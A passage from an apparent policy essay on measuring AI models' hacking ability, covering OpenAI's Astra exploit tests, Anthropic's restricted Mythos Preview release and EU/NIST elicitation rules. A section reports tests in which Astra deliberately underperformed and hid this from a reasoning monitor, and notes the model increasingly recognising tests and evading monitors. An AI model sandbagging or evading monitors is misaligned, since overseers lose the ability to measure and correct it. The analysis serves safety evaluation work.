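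The most direct evidence on Critical capability came from OpenAI's experts, who tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and built working exploits.

Astra first exploited the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system exploit took less than 12 hours.

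For this work, OpenAI used Codex, its general coding agent, at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. This took much more compute than a typical benchmark run, but the scaffold had no security-specific components. OpenAI could still conclude that the model was Critical, because the results were a lower bound on its capability and already passed the threshold.

Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one browser test, Astra took control of a process only when the browser's content sandbox was switched off, and a complete attack would have needed a way out of that sandbox. But OpenAI's experts saw Astra complete such an attack.

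Differences in elicitation could explain this. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and a large team of agents. But the targets also differed, and the two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, a developer that relied only on Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

OpenAI's published evidence doesn't quite match its definition either. The card describes exploits for one browser and one operating system, while the definition calls for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had to generalise from these cases and benchmark results, and it does not report how many other targets its experts tried. Later tests by Britain's AISI gave some support to that generalisation, as Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports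 that cyber safeguards were disabled in those tests.

The Astra card still calls its evaluations a lower bound, in nearly the same words as the GPT-5.4 card, but that description isn't right for every score. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

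To check, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, so the main finding didn't depend on memory. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. But the case shows that M can be too high as well as too low, and a developer that adds a large allowance to an inflated score will restrict too early.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on 17 November, separates the evaluations that informed its Critical assessment from others that OpenAI ran for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that both new models are Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so underestimating their capability can no longer put the models in the wrong category, but it could still lead the company to build safeguards that are too weak.

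### Ability that a model could hide

Testing with more tools and longer runs leaves less capability unmeasured only if the model is trying to succeed. A model might instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could score low on purpose without being caught. When researchers told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The lower score therefore understated the model's accuracy by about 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same drop.

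Astra was better than Sol at hiding deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. With Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence of an ability rather than a habit. When researchers told it only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it did not become harder to catch on this test. The tests covered knowledge questions and programming, not hacking. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had found that GPT-5.4 underperformed only when testers gave it an explicit goal that made a low score useful.

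Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide its ability, but it would need to recognise tests in order to underperform only on them.

In cybersecurity, sandbagging would most undermine a finding that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's exploit for the official browser release is evidence of ability even if Astra held back elsewhere. If a future model fails every such test, its developer will have less reason than before to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

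### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the large increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could look for and repair weaknesses in important software.

In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Mythos Preview could attack small company networks that had weak security and no active defences, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the cyber chapter in the model's system card. It did not find new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But its performance was still improving at the token limit, so Anthropic had a specific reason to expect that it would do at least somewhat better with more tokens.

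Restricting access protects against that gain in a way that refusals don't. Once a model is generally available, anyone can try new scaffolds, spend more on each attempt or look for ways around its safeguards. Far fewer people can do this when only approved organisations have access. The developer can then be wrong about d and still limit the harm, if it chooses its partners well and nobody steals the model.

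Limiting access to approved partners leaves out many defenders. A small software company outside the programme had to wait, even if its code was as vulnerable as a partner's.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about two weeks later, making GPT-5.5 widely available. Ziegler described the model as "rather comparable" to Mythos Preview. That description fits the results on XBOW's web benchmark, but Mythos Preview was further ahead in exploit development, which may matter more for severe harm. OpenAI also applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, so the companies were choosing between limits on who could use a model and limits on what most users could do with it. Their different decisions therefore don't show that either company misjudged its model's ability.

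### What early access for platform makers can fix

Both companies gave XBOW early access to these models. Ziegler wrote in May that Anthropic had invited XBOW about two months earlier to help assess Mythos Preview, which would put the invitation before the model's announcement. Ten XBOW employees tried the model in Claude Code and as an engine for XBOW's own agents. XBOW was also in a select group given GPT-5.5, which it had for about two weeks before publishing its results in April.

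This lets a developer learn what its model does on a working commercial platform before it finalizes the safeguards, rather than a week after release, as in the GPT-5 case. Platform makers also know how to adapt their software to a new model, and they have targets that developers lack.

Such testing can quickly lead to a correction, as it did in one case from biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

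Missing refusals are easier to fix than a mistaken estimate of ability. If a platform maker found that a model was far more capable than expected, the developer might have to build new safeguards or delay the release. Two or three weeks may also be too short to discover such a mistake. AISI could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra during agentic work, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

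XBOW's tests also cover only part of what determines a High or Critical rating. Because OpenAI gives web vulnerabilities little weight, a gain of 20 points on XBOW's web applications would not put a model 20 points closer to T. XBOW used Mythos Preview to examine browser code and firmware, but reported those results mostly in words.

XBOW also has a commercial interest in a large estimate of d. Ziegler's post on Mythos Preview calls a model "a brain without a body" and invites readers to ask for a demonstration of the platform. But XBOW may also want to stay on good terms with the developers that choose who gets early access. These incentives conflict, and XBOW did publish unfavourable findings about Mythos Preview, but neither incentive favours a neutral estimate.

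Early access would be more informative if developers and platform makers agreed in advance to run a plain coding agent and the platform on the same tasks, with the same model and budget. A third party could hold the tasks and publish the result regardless of the outcome. XBOW was well placed to make this comparison because it tried Mythos Preview in both Claude Code and its own agents, but Ziegler's post doesn't give comparable scores for the two.

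### What official texts require

The European Union has the most specific official rules on elicitation. Article 55 of its AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

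The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a company can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Their tests must draw out at least as much capability as realistic misusers could, using scaffolding and tools at least equal to those the companies expect people to use with the model. The chapter also calls for a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation (the allowance m in the example above), but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

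Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and show this in some other way.

The wording about expected use could matter in cases like GPT-5's. Developers know that security companies build platforms around their models, so a strict reading would require them to test with a comparable platform, while a looser one would accept a good general coding agent. The studies that compared such platforms with general coding agents on XBOW's public challenges found gaps of about 5 to 10 points, so the choice of reading may matter less than whether the developer allows enough time and tokens for testing.

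In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, first issued in July 2024, recommend a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the developer is willing to accept. Like the EU's Code, they let the developer set the size of the margin.

### How large the allowance should be

The best argument for a wide allowance is that underestimating a model's capability can do much more harm than overestimating it. If the first mistake could lead to a catastrophe of the kind OpenAI's framework addresses, and the second would inconvenience security professionals for some months, a developer should take precautions even when it thinks a model is probably below the threshold.

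The untested gain can also be large, as AISI's comparison of token budgets showed. And d can grow after release as people build better scaffolds for the same model, so an allowance based only on the tools available at release would soon be too small.

Restrictions, however, do more than inconvenience defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a vulnerability is real and decide what to repair first. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. An unapproved defender therefore loses nearly all of this help, while a determined criminal may turn to another model.

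OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work that has no obvious connection to security, including long-running agent tasks.

A wide allowance is also hard to check. A developer can nearly always say that it "cannot rule out" some further ability, and would restrict every model if it applied that standard without limit. The standard works better when developers tie it to scores chosen in advance, as OpenAI did with its canary thresholds for GPT-5.4. Outsiders could judge those scores more easily if the company published them with its estimate of d.

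GPT-5 illustrates the risk of overcorrecting. XBOW showed that the model was better at attacking web applications than OpenAI's results suggested, but nobody has published evidence that it reached the High threshold in any scaffold. If OpenAI had added a large allowance for missed capability because of XBOW's results, it might have restricted GPT-5 for months over a skill that counts little towards that threshold.

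Better testing reduces this conflict because it replaces part of the allowance with a measurement. Vetted access also reduces it, by lowering R for the defenders who qualify. In the formula above, a lower R means the developer should act at a lower probability. OpenAI has moved in this direction since Astra's release, and in November it introduced a separate cybersecurity model for trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

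How much missed capability a developer should allow for also depends on whether it can restrict the model after release. OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers if a platform maker later finds the model more capable than expected. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, so before release it needs to allow for years of improvements by other people.
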